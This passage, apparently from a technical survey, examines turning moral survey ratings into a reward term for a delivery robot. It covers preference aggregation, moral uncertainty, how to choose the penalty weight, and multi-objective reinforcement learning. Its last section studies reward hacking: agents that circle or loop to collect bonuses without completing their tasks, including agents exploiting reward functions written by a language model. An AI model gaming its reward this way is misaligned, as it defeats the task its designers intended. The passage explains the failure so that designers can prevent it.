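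Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that under this kind of averaging, the smaller of two groups wins less than its proportionate share of disputes, and that the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. Suppose there are two features, and groups of 60% and 40% have weight vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. Suppose also that the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. The average vector lies about 34° from the majority's and 56° from the minority's, so the delivery robot would side with the minority in about 37% of disputes. If the groups' vectors were 150° apart, it would do so in about 26%.

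The problem gets worse if people know how the designer will use their answers, because they can then answer strategically. Feffer and colleagues found that strategic answering does not always reach a stable pattern, and that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is an equilibrium in pure strategies. People can exaggerate ratings too. If the robot's customers gave entering the crowd +1 instead of their honest −0.3, they would move the mean from −0.6 to 0.05. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses removing the incentive to exaggerate by picking one respondent at random and doing what that person wants. But a robot that did this for every delivery would sometimes follow the respondent with the most unusual views.

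Fourteen choices are few for estimating 23 weights. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), who also used Moral Machine data, address this by using other respondents' choices to help estimate each person's weights. Each person has a set of weights on 18 abstract features, such as being old or being a doctor. The model assumes that these weights follow a bell curve around the average for that person's group, called the group norm, and it infers the norm, the spread and everyone's individual weights together. It also estimates which weights tend to go together. For example, if people who value infants highly also value pregnant women highly, a respondent's choices about infants are informative about both. To illustrate the method, Kim and colleagues inferred a group norm from the 1,287 choices of 99 Danish respondents.

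To test the model, the researchers fitted it to eight choices per person and predicted that person's remaining five. Its accuracy rose as they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128. A version that fitted each person separately did not improve, because it made no use of other people's answers. In a separate check, American respondents took longer over the dilemmas where the model's predictions were less certain, as one would expect if those dilemmas were harder.

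Kim and colleagues leave open how a machine should combine different people's views, and suggest Noothigattu's method as a complement. Using the group norm as the survey term would average those views again, with an extra pull towards the middle, because the model moves the estimate for anyone who gave few answers towards the group's. If the group consists of two camps, the norm may describe a view that hardly anyone holds.

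### What pooled choices measure

Companies that train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ask people to choose between pairs of answers. They then usually pool the choices and fit one set of scores, instead of modeling each person separately. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that scores from the Bradley–Terry model rank the options as a Borda count would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that such a ranking can leave a majority dissatisfied and erase a rare but important preference.

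A designer's decision to ask about waiting can reverse the order of the robot's other two options, even if no respondent ranks waiting first. Suppose 60% of respondents rank the crowd first, the back streets second and waiting last, while 40% rank the back streets first, waiting second and the crowd last. For every five people, the back streets earn 7 Borda points, the crowd 6 and waiting 2. If every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit implies that about 58% of people prefer the back streets to the crowd, although only 40% do. If the designer leaves waiting out of the questionnaire, the crowd scores higher than the back streets, because 60% prefer it.

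*The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds another distortion. For normally distributed data, the pooled fit amounts to a weighted average of people's utilities, with more weight on people whose choices are less predictable. If someone chooses one option with probability p, their weight is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for someone evenly torn and 0.0475 for someone who chooses the same way 95% of the time. The decided person's larger utilities partly offset the low weight, but that person still counts for much less than in a plain average. If the people who strongly object to robots in the square are also the most consistent, a reward term fitted this way will understate their objection, making the robot more likely to drive through.

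Sometimes no set of scores can represent majority preferences. Suppose three equal groups rank the options from best to worst. The first group's order is back streets, crowd, waiting; the second's is crowd, waiting, back streets; and the third's is waiting, back streets, crowd. Two thirds then prefer the back streets to the crowd, two thirds prefer the crowd to waiting, and two thirds prefer waiting to the back streets. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, for general preferences, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. Respondents judging a delivery route may have similar enough preferences to avoid a cycle. If they don't, any fitting procedure that outputs one number per action will still put the actions in some order.

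Ranked ballots can keep each person's judgments separate until the vote. In Freedman's method, each juror's own reward model ranks the options and a voting rule picks the winner, so multiplying one juror's scores by ten doesn't change the result. The choice of rule matters more when the jurors differ. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four rules in seven cases out of nine, while mixed juries did so in one out of three. A ballot also produces only a winner, but the survey term needs a number. Borda points would provide one, but they have the same dependence on irrelevant options that pushed the robot from one route to the other.

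### Situations nobody rated

A survey covers only a few of the thousands of situations the robot will meet, so its ratings have to be extended to the rest. Wynn and colleagues' agent did this by similarity; the models above add up the weights of the features present. Suppose the respondents had ten people in mind when they gave the crowd −0.6, and the designer assumes each person contributes equally. Each then contributes −0.06. At λ = 3 the robot drives through a group of nine, with a score of −0.54, and goes round a group of ten. That cutoff follows from the assumption of equal contributions, and no respondent chose it. For 30 people the model predicts −1.8, lower than any answer the questionnaire allowed.

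Anything the features leave out cannot affect the score. If the designer recorded only the number of people, the robot would treat ten commuters and ten people at a memorial service alike. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that Moral Machine's features include gender and profession, which arguably should not decide who lives, and omit the probability and degree of harm. Choosing features is therefore a moral decision that the designer makes before anyone answers the survey.

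### From shares of respondents to credences

A designer may prefer to treat the survey as evidence about moral views instead of actions. If 60% of respondents hold one view and 40% another, the agent can have a credence of 0.6 in the first view and 0.4 in the second. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman set out the mathematics. Each moral theory i has a choice-worthiness function Wᵢ, which gives a number to each action according to how good the theory holds it to be in a given state. With Cᵢ as the credence in theory i, the expected choice-worthiness of an action is

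C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + …,

and an ordinary reinforcement learner can use this sum as its reward. If each respondent counts as a theory and all have equal credence, the sum is the mean rating. The designer's arithmetic is the same as before, but the interpretation has changed, from what people think to how likely each view is to be correct.

Suppose that 60% of respondents rate crossing the square −1 and the detour 0, while the other 40%, who live along the back streets, rate the detour −1 and crossing 0. Crossing scores 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 and the detour scores 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, so the detour ranks higher. If the residents' scale were doubled, so that they rated the detour −2, it would score −0.8 and crossing would rank higher. With the task reward included and λ = 10, this doubling switches the robot's route from the back streets (3.29, against 3 for crossing) to the crowded square (3, against −0.71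 for the detour).

It is hard to say what would make one scale correct, because doubling all of a theory's numbers leaves its preferences unchanged, and two theories may have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Under their utilitarian theory, which is based on the number of people harmed, diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing −X. Under their deontological theory, which is based on harm the agent causes, diverting is worth −1 and doing nothing 0. With X = 5 and credences of 0.6 in the utilitarian theory and 0.4 in the deontological one, the weighted score is −1 for diverting and −3 for doing nothing, so the agent diverts. Changing the deontological −1 to −10 lowers the score for diverting to −4.6, so the agent does nothing.

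Questionnaire respondents may use different scales even if they all answer between −1 and +1. One may use −1 for the worst thing a delivery robot could do, and another for a nuisance. Ecoffet and Lehman allow that a common scale may exist but be hard to find, and suggest asking human experts for it directly or inferring it from the actions those experts recommend.

### Voting between moral theories

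Where no common scale exists, Ecoffet and Lehman propose making each theory's influence depend only on its credence. In their method, Nash voting, each theory is represented by a separate learning agent with the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions. The action with the highest credence-weighted vote wins. Doubling the back-street residents' scale now has no effect. But when there is only one decision to make, each agent spends its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins even if little is at stake for its supporters. The 60% would send the robot down the back streets even if they barely minded crossing and the residents cared a great deal. Nash voting also never deliberately chose a compromise when the trolley experiments included a middle option acceptable under both theories.

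Variance voting takes each theory's expected return for every action, subtracts the mean and divides by the theory's typical spread. In the robot's case, if we count only the survey scores, the 60% have −1 for crossing and 0 for the detour. Their mean is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so their votes are −1 and +1. The residents' votes are +1 and −1. If the residents' scale is doubled, their mean and standard deviation double too, so their votes stay the same. The detour wins by 0.2 to −0.2 in either case. This method does find compromises in the trolley experiments, and it responds to higher stakes.

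The weakness of variance voting is that adding an option no theory favors can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" action to the trolley problem, which the utilitarian theory rates −300 and the deontological one −10. In a single choice with X = 5 and credences of 0.6 in the utilitarian theory and 0.4 in the deontological one, variance voting diverts the trolley without the doomsday action. With it, doing nothing wins by 0.74 to 0.67, because the utilitarian theory's ratings are now so spread out that the difference between one death and five barely affects the scores. Some defect of this sort is unavoidable, since Arrow's theorem implies that a deterministic voting system must be a dictatorship if it ignores irrelevant options and never picks an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative.

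The robot's policy also depends on how the designer divides moral opinion into separate views and how the agent estimates each view's long-run value. In a version of voting that Ecoffet and Lehman reject, a view's voting power is the square root of its budget, so two small budgets give more votes than one budget of the same total size. Splitting a 40% deontological view into two near-identical views of 20% therefore turns a narrow defeat into a narrow win. A designer who sorts respondents into camps could produce the same effect by accident. The estimate of long-run value can cause a different problem. If the agent assumes that a view will also control every later step, it may lie to a guard to reach a man it could push in front of the trolley, and then not push him because that view is outvoted. The lie then achieves nothing, which neither view favours. A single summed reward avoids this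 because one learner plans the whole sequence.

### When one view dominates the sum

Even on a shared scale, a moral view with very low credence can determine the choice if its scores are large enough. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot with time to enter one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left has a 50% chance of containing four. Under utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.99, the left room scores −1 and the right −2. Under deontology, with a credence of 0.01, abandoning a person in plain sight is a near-absolute wrong, and the left room scores −10,000 and the right −1,000. The credence-weighted sums are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, although utilitarianism favors the left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this can happen under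 expected choice-worthiness however small the credence in the minority view is.

Szabo and colleagues suggest two replacements for the mean. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme evaluations at each end, up to a chosen share of the credence. With a share of 10%, it discards the deontological evaluations and the robot goes left. A weighted median also sends the robot left, and they prove that no set of views with less than half the credence can systematically dominate it. They acknowledge that a view with more than half the credence always determines the median, however much is at stake according to the other views.

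For the delivery robot, a small change in survey answers can cause a large change in the median. If 51% of respondents answer −1 and 49% answer 0, the median is −1, the short route returns 6 at λ = 3, and the robot takes the back streets. If two in every hundred respondents changed their answer from −1 to 0, the median would be 0 and the penalty would disappear, while the mean would rise only from −0.51 to −0.49.

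Someone who accepts expected choice-worthiness can defend the result in the firefighting case. If there is a 1% chance that leaving the person is thousands of times worse than anything could be under utilitarianism, then perhaps the robot should go right, just as people insure against unlikely fires. But this defence depends on the numbers being accurate, and Szabo and colleagues themselves call theirs a numerical proxy for the force of an obligation. Rescaling the numbers to a common range isn't neutral either, because the obligation is enormous according to the theory that imposes it.

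A bounded survey scale mostly prevents the problem. If one respondent in a hundred answers −1 and the rest answer 0, the mean falls by only 0.01. But the designer can reintroduce the problem when coding the answers. If the questionnaire has a box for "never acceptable" and the designer codes it as −100, one respondent in a hundred ticking that box lowers the mean by 1, which is enough at λ = 3 to keep the robot out of the square.

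### Whether a share of opinion is a degree of belief

Ecoffet and Lehman mention a survey of stakeholders as one way to set credences, and Szabo and colleagues define a credence as the extent to which a society advocates a theory. Neither paper argues that a view held by 60% of people deserves a credence of 0.6. One reason to survey many people is that combining their moral views may cancel out mistakes particular to individuals, a suggestion Noothigattu and colleagues quote from earlier work. Opinions would then be evidence for a moral view, but evidence doesn't generally justify a credence equal to the share of people who hold the view.

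Suppose that 100 respondents judge independently whether entering the crowd is wrong, that each has a 60% chance of being right, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If 60 say it is wrong and 40 say it isn't, the odds that it is wrong are 1.5²⁰ to 1, or about 3,300 to 1, which gives a credence above 0.999. If instead all 100 took their opinion from one of two newspapers, the split reflects little more than the newspapers' circulation and should hardly change anyone's credence. In either case, the credence would match the 60% share only by coincidence. A whole society can also be wrong. Freedman expects that if researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956 and fixed its values to their own, people today would find those values repressive.

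Fairness is a better argument for using the shares. People who have to live with the robot arguably deserve a say in its conduct whether or not their moral opinions are correct, and 60% of the people can then have 60% of the say. Szabo and colleagues come close to this argument when they appeal to the "democratic motivation" for accommodating several views. If fairness is the reason for using the shares, the designer should repeat the survey when the population or its opinions change, and a good new moral argument makes no difference until it persuades respondents. A designer who treats 0.6 as a credence has to revise it on hearing the argument, even if no respondent's answer changes.

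## Finding the weight at which the optimal policy changes

Once every action has a score, the designer has to choose the weight λ. At a low weight the robot drives through the crowd, as it would without the survey, and at a high enough weight it takes the back streets. A little algebra gives the weight at which it switches.

### The critical weight

Write T(π) for the task return of a policy π and S(π) for its survey return, so that its return under R + λM is T(π) + λS(π). Let π* be the policy that is optimal for the task alone. A rival policy π beats π* when T(π) + λS(π) is greater than T(π*) + λS(π*), or, after rearranging, when

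λ × [S(π) − S(π*)] > T(π*) − T(π).

The left side is the rival's gain in survey return multiplied by the weight λ, and the right side is its loss in task return, which cannot be negative because no policy has a higher task return than π*. A rival with no gain in survey return therefore never overtakes π*. Any other rival overtakes it once λ exceeds the rival's loss divided by its gain. The critical weight is the smallest of these ratios.

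Taking the back streets lowers task return by 1.71 and raises survey return by 0.6, a ratio of 1.71 / 0.6 = 2.85. Waiting forever also raises survey return by 0.6 but lowers task return by 9, a ratio of 15. The critical weight is the smaller ratio, 2.85, at which both routes have a total return of 7.29. Waiting never becomes optimal, even at weights above 15, because the back streets have the same survey return and a higher task return.

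The cutoff of −0.57 at λ = 3 came from the same inequality, solved for the score instead of the weight. If the designer doubled every score, the critical weight would halve, so the meaning of a weight depends on the scale of the scores. The score of −0.6 is a sample mean, so the critical weight of 2.85 has sampling error too.

A larger task has too many rival policies to list. With 20 squares and four actions in each, there are about 1.1 trillion policies. The designer can instead find the smallest ratio by starting at a weight high enough that π* is no longer optimal and using an ordinary planning algorithm to find the best policy at that weight. That policy's ratio of loss to gain becomes the next weight to try. Each ratio is lower than the one before, because a policy that beats π* at some weight must have a ratio below that weight. When no policy beats π* at the current weight, that weight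 is the critical one.

### A bound for large tasks

Some tasks are too large even for that, and a designer may want a guarantee before solving anything. If no score is larger than m in size, each step contributes between −m and m to the survey return. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), every policy's survey return lies between −m/(1 − γ) and m/(1 − γ), and no rival can gain more than 2m/(1 − γ) over π*. A rival whose task return is lower by more than

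2λm/(1 − γ)

therefore cannot take over.

The designer can use this bound before running the survey. On a scale from −1 to +1, m is at most 1, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 20λ. At λ = 0.1, the survey term can lower task return by at most 2 units.

The bound is a very cautious estimate of the critical weight. With m = 0.6 and a closest rival policy that trails by 1.71, it guarantees that the robot's route stays the same only for weights below 1.71 × 0.1 / 1.2 = 0.1425, a twentieth of the true critical weight. The robot enters the crowd only once and no action has a positive score, but the bound allows for a task-optimal policy that collects −0.6 and a rival that collects +0.6 at every step forever. Restricting the scores to between −0.6 and 0 would double the guaranteed weight to 0.285. The bound also loosens as the discount factor approaches 1, and is 200λ at γ = 0.99.

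### When several policies are equally good at the task

Sometimes a rival policy does as well at the task as π*. Its loss is then 0, and any positive weight makes the agent prefer whichever of the tied policies has the best survey return. Suppose an alley also led from the depot to the customer's door in two steps. The routes through the alley and the crowd would both have a task return of 9, and if respondents minded the alley less, λ = 0.001 would be enough to send the robot through it. Such ties are common in grid tasks. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has 48,620 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one.

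This is the least controversial use of a survey term because it doesn't reduce the task return, and the designer can calculate the range of weights over which that holds. If respondents rated the alley −0.1, the robot would prefer it to the back streets until λ reached 1.71 / 0.1 = 17.1. Below that weight, the survey term only breaks the tie. Weights at the bottom of the range are still a poor choice for a learning agent. At λ = 0.001, the alley's return is only 0.0005 higher than the crowd's, and errors in the agent's estimates could easily be larger than that.

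Ties can also make a survey term look stronger than it is. A robot that avoids the crowd by taking an equally quick alley might drive through the crowd if the alley were closed.

### Why behaviour changes in jumps

For any one policy, T(π) + λS(π) plotted against λ is a straight line that starts at the policy's task return and has the policy's survey return as its slope. The best achievable value at each weight is the height of the highest line there, so the best value plotted against λ is the upper edge of all the lines, which is convex and made of straight pieces. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the convexity for any number of weighted rewards, from every state. For the robot, the upper edge is 9 − 0.6λ up to λ = 2.85 and a flat 7.29 after that.

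Along each straight piece the same policy stays optimal, so behaviour changes only at the corners. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2.8 makes the penalty more than five times as large but doesn't change the robot's route, while raising it from 2.8 to 2.9 moves the route to the other side of the neighbourhood. A designer who raised the weight slowly and watched a fully trained robot would see no change for a long time, and might well conclude that the survey term was broken. In a task with many states, there can be so many corners that behaviour seems to change smoothly.

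The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right. Here the slope is the survey return of the optimal policy, so raising the weight λ never lowers that return. By the same argument, it never raises the task return. These results hold whether or not the survey return is a good measure of moral behavior.

### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose the robot can also take a three-step route past the edge of the crowd. The parcel arrives on the third step, so its reward is discounted twice and the task return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, between those of the other two routes. There may be no weight at which the robot takes this route, even if respondents dislike it less than driving through the middle.

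| Weight | Through the crowd | Past the edge, if its survey return is −0.4 | Past the edge, if its survey return is −0.2 | Back streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.29 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.29 |

If the edge route has a survey return of −0.4, it beats the crowd only when 0.2λ > 0.9, or λ > 4.5, and beats the back streets only when 0.4λ < 0.81, or λ < 2.025, so no weight makes it optimal. If its survey return is −0.2, it is optimal at every weight between 2.25 and 4.05. The edge route can beat both alternatives only if its survey return is above about −0.284, the value at which all three routes tie at λ = 2.85.

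In the −0.2 case, the new route also lowers the critical weight from 2.85 to 2.25, which the search described earlier finds in two rounds. At λ = 10, the back streets are best, with a ratio of 2.85. At λ = 2.85, the edge route is best, with a ratio of 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. At λ = 2.25, no route scores higher than the one through the crowd.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several separate rewards, distinguish the Pareto front from the convex hull. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy is at least as good on every reward and better on one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the convex hull as the set of policies that maximise a weighted sum of the rewards for some choice of weights. The edge route with a survey return of −0.4 is on the Pareto front but not on the hull. Deschamps,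 Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give a similar example of a self-driving car, where one reasonable way to drive is never selected, whatever the weights on speed and comfort.

Potential-based shaping doesn't help find the weight at which the optimal policy changes, since it shifts every policy's return equally. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that it leaves the Pareto front unchanged.

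The edge route is no longer Pareto optimal if the robot may choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the crowd and the back streets has an expected task return of 8.145 and an expected survey return of −0.3, both better than the edge route's 8.1 and −0.4. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves in general that when random policies are allowed, every policy on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum.

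The coin toss is of limited use. It is optimal only at λ = 2.85, where always driving through the crowd is also optimal, so tossing the coin doesn't increase the robot's expected reward. Deschamps and colleagues also cite work showing that tuning a random policy to produce a particular pair of returns is infeasible in practice.

People in the square may not care about averages either. On mornings when the coin toss selects the crowd, they get the full intrusion. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company with two clients and a truck that serves only one of them on each run. The service is fair on average, but the client left out could still end the contract. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) considers agents with a game reward and an ethical penalty for each violation. It shows that a plot of average return against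 average violations does not distinguish an agent trained to do well in every episode from one trained to do well on average.

A designer can get the edge route by using a rule that isn't a weighted sum. For example, the rule could ask for the fastest delivery in which no single run has a survey return below −0.5. The crowd route breaks this limit, the coin toss breaks it on half its mornings, and the edge route is faster than the back streets, so the edge route is chosen. The drawback is that a rule about whole runs generally needs special methods, whereas any standard learning algorithm can maximise a weighted sum of rewards, because the sum is itself a reward.

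### A weight that guarantees ethical behaviour

The critical weight is the point at which the task-optimal policy first stops being optimal. In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar instead ask how large the weight must be for every optimal policy to be ethical. They are concerned with cases where partial success is unacceptable. A robot sent to buy something should never decide to steal it, so a penalty that reduces the reward for theft is not enough if stealing can still be optimal.

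Ethical embedding, the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, starts from a task reward and an ethical reward. The ethical reward has two parts: a penalty for breaking norms, which is never positive, and a reward for praiseworthy actions, which is never negative. An ethical policy has the highest possible return on both parts. The agent should learn an "ethical-optimal" policy, which has the highest task return of any ethical policy. The researchers assume that the task has finitely many states and actions and that at least one ethical policy exists.

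Under those assumptions, they prove that a sufficient weight exists. Every unethical policy has a lower ethical return than the ethical ones, so above some weight its total return is also lower. There are finitely many policies that don't randomise, so the largest of those weights is enough for all of them. This embedding weight is calculated like the critical weight, except that it is the largest ratio measured from the ethical-optimal policy rather than the smallest measured from the task-optimal one. If we treat the survey return as the ethical return, the robot with an edge route at −0.2 has a critical weight of 2.25 and an embedding weight of 4.05. Between those weights, it no longer drives through the middle of the crowd but still drives past the edge.

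To find the weight, the algorithm first computes the part of the convex hull that positive weights can reach. It uses a known procedure, Convex Hull Value Iteration, which takes on the order of n log n times as long as solving the task for a single reward, where n is the number of policies on the hull. It then takes the policy on the hull with the highest ethical return and the one with the second-highest, and solves for the weight at which the two tie. Any larger weight makes the policy with the highest ethical return optimal.

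Comparing only two policies is enough because the runner-up on the hull is the last one that the ethical policy overtakes as λ rises. Using a runner-up from outside the hull would give a weight that is too low. For example, if the robot's edge route has a survey return of −0.4, second only to that of the back streets, the two routes tie at λ = 2.025. But at λ = 2.5 the optimal policy is still to drive through the crowd.

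Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world, the Public Civility Game. Garbage blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can shove the garbage aside, possibly into another agent walking next to it, or take the time to push it to a wastebasket. The other agent moves forward at every step, except that it stays put on the first step half the time. The task reward is 20 at the goal and −1 for every other step. The ethical reward is −10 for hitting the other agent and 10 for binning the garbage. With a discount factor of 0.7, three policies make up the hull.

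| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Optimal for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The critical weight in this game is 0.52, and the embedding weight is 0.7. The researchers set the weight to 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values by trial and error. In under 1,500 episodes, the agent's returns settled at 0.59 and 2.4, the same as the binning policy's.

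That result confirms the calculation in a game small enough to solve exactly. It doesn't show how well a weight just above the minimum would work for a less exact learner. At a weight of 0.71, binning the garbage is worth 2.294 and merely avoiding the other agent is worth 2.282, about half a per cent less. An agent with slightly wrong estimates could easily settle on merely avoiding the other agent. A larger weight would widen the gap, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest one that works, to interfere as little as possible with the original task.

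The same game shows that a weight means little without the scale of the rewards. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses ethical rewards a tenth the size, which moves the switches to weights of 5.2 and 7. Yet the paper gives the weight used in training as 0.71, apparently left over from the earlier version. At that weight, with the new rewards, the optimal policy would still be to throw the garbage aside.

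### Several values at once

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the method to a ranked list of moral values. Their agent must do as well as possible on the top value, then as well as possible on each lower value without doing worse on any ranked above it. They prove that every finite task has a set of positive weights that reproduces this ranking, and they find small weights by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints.

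The paper's example is a simulated car that ranks safety above comfort and comfort above reaching its destination. Its hull has 14 policies. With a weight of 1 on the destination, weights of 0.75 and 0.55 on the two moral values are enough to make the optimal policy one that never hits a pedestrian or a bump. That policy's task return is 6, down from 10.

Computing the hull is the slow step. On synthetic grids with seven positions per dimension, the average time rose from about 6 seconds with four rewards to 49 with five, 696 with six and 17,272 (nearly five hours) with seven. Choosing the weights afterwards took milliseconds. A single survey term adds only one reward to the task, so the number of rewards is not a problem in that case, but it could become one if a designer gave each group of respondents its own reward.

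### What the method needs from a survey

Computing the hull this way requires a model of the task that gives the probability of each outcome of every move. Ordinary reinforcement learning can work without such a model, and moral surveys don't provide one.

The moral input is harder to match to a survey. In the 2022 version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues represent a moral value as a consistent set of norms, which forbid, permit or require actions, and a score from −1 to 1 for how good or bad each action is. The robot survey uses the same scale, but the method ignores the negative scores. Breaking any norm carries a fixed penalty of 1, and a bad action that no norm forbids gets 0. If a norm forbids entering the crowd, the robot is penalised as if the respondents had answered −1, and the critical weight becomes 1.71. If no norm forbids it, their −0.6 has no effect and no weight will change the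 route. The designer therefore has to ask respondents whether the robot may enter the crowd at all, because they can rate it as bad without saying it should be forbidden.

The assumption that an ethical policy exists can fail too. Suppose respondents forbid entering the crowd and praise deliveries that take only two steps. The only two-step route goes through the crowd, so no policy is best on both the prohibition and the praise. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a single reward for obeying norms instead of two parts, which is closer to a survey term. With a single score there is always a best policy, but "ethical" then means only that the policy has the highest survey return.

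Giving that policy absolute priority can have strange results when the scores are averages. Suppose one respondent in a hundred rates the back streets −1 and the others rate them 0, for a mean of −0.01. Suppose also that nobody objects to a twelve-step route round the edge of town, which has a task return of 0.9¹¹ × 10, or about 3.14. The ethical-optimal policy is now to drive round the town, and the embedding weight rises from 2.85 to about 415, because the robot has to give up 4.15 in task return to gain 0.01 in survey return. Very few respondents would have asked for that, and a difference of 0.01 might be sampling error.

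When there are several values, someone also has to rank them. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* that the car's ethical behaviour depends on the ranking. Average ratings of separate actions don't provide a ranking of values, and respondents may well disagree about it.

Another paper by the same lead author uses no weight. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) compute the whole Pareto front and let an organisation's decision-makers pick a policy from it, using a fire department's protocols as their example. They assume only that one policy is preferable to another if it does better on one value and no worse on the others. For the delivery robot, the front would include the route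 past the edge of the crowd even with a survey return of −0.4, and someone could choose it. In larger tasks, though, a Pareto front can contain far more policies than anyone could compute or read through.

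## How an agent can collect survey reward without behaving well

So far the survey has only given the robot actions to avoid, but a designer may also want to reward it for some of the actions people approve of. If the robot can earn the same positive score repeatedly, its optimal policy may be to keep doing that and never deliver the parcel. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

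### Bonuses an agent can earn repeatedly

The classic case is a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Lecture slides on the theorem by Ng and colleagues quote their account of the first experiments, in which the agent earned a reward for getting closer to the goal and paid no penalty for moving away again. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Roughly half of each lap brought it nearer the goal and earned a reward, and the other half cost nothing. (Retellings differ. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes the extra reward as one for balancing.)

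The same slides simplify the problem to a few states in a row. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring states gains 1 per round trip. Without discounting, its total reward grows without limit. With γ = 0.9, moving back and forth forever would be worth only about 5.8, and the agent would head for the goal.

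Parr also describes a soccer robot with an extra reward for getting the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. People usually attribute this story to David Andre and Astro Teller, but it does not appear in *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999), their report on a simulated team. The report describes a scoring rule that would have prevented this behavior. Kicking the ball could earn players at most a hundredth of a point in total, while a single goal earned a full point, so no amount of kicking could make up for a goal.

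Rewards written by language models can have the same fault. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the generated functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a high total reward and completed the task only about 5% of the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, receiving 0.02 on every step forever gives a total discounted reward of 2.

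Wang and colleagues' system flags a reward function when the average total reward exceeds 0.5 while the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. The language model then rewrites the function in response to the warning. With up to three rounds of revision, success in this grid world averaged 97.6%, compared with 58.3% for functions written without revision. This warning may account for little of the improvement. Success reached 87.6% when the model received the success figures and a fixed list of common faults but no warnings. In small reruns, turning this warning off made almost no difference in the key-and-door world and raised success from 71% to 100% in another, apparently because false alarms had led the model to rewrite functions that worked.

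### A robot that never stops helping

Suppose a passer-by drops their shopping in front of the depot just as the delivery robot is about to set off. Respondents rate helping +0.8. Helping takes two steps and brings the robot back to its starting point, where the shopping falls again. The robot can therefore earn 0.8λ every two steps, and helping for ever is worth

0.8λ × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.8λ/0.19, or about 4.21λ.

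At low weights, the best alternative is the short route, worth 9 − 0.6λ. Helping forever becomes worth more than the short route once λ passes 1.87, well below the weight of 2.85 that would keep the robot out of the crowd.

| Weight | Crowd, no help | Back streets, no help | Help once, then back streets | Help for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.40 | 7.29 | 6.70 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 7.80 | 7.29 | 7.50 | 8.42 |
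| 3 | 7.20 | 7.29 | 8.30 | 12.63 |

The designer presumably wanted the robot to pick up the shopping and then deliver the parcel by the back streets. No single weight produces that behavior. Below 1.87 the robot leaves the shopping on the ground and drives through the crowd, and above 1.87 it never delivers. It won't help just once and then deliver, because each round returns it to the same state, so if helping is the best action the first time, it is the best action every time.

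Lowering the rating for helping doesn't solve this. At a rating of +0.4, the robot would take the back streets for weights between 2.85 and about 3.46, but it would drive past the shopping on the way without helping.

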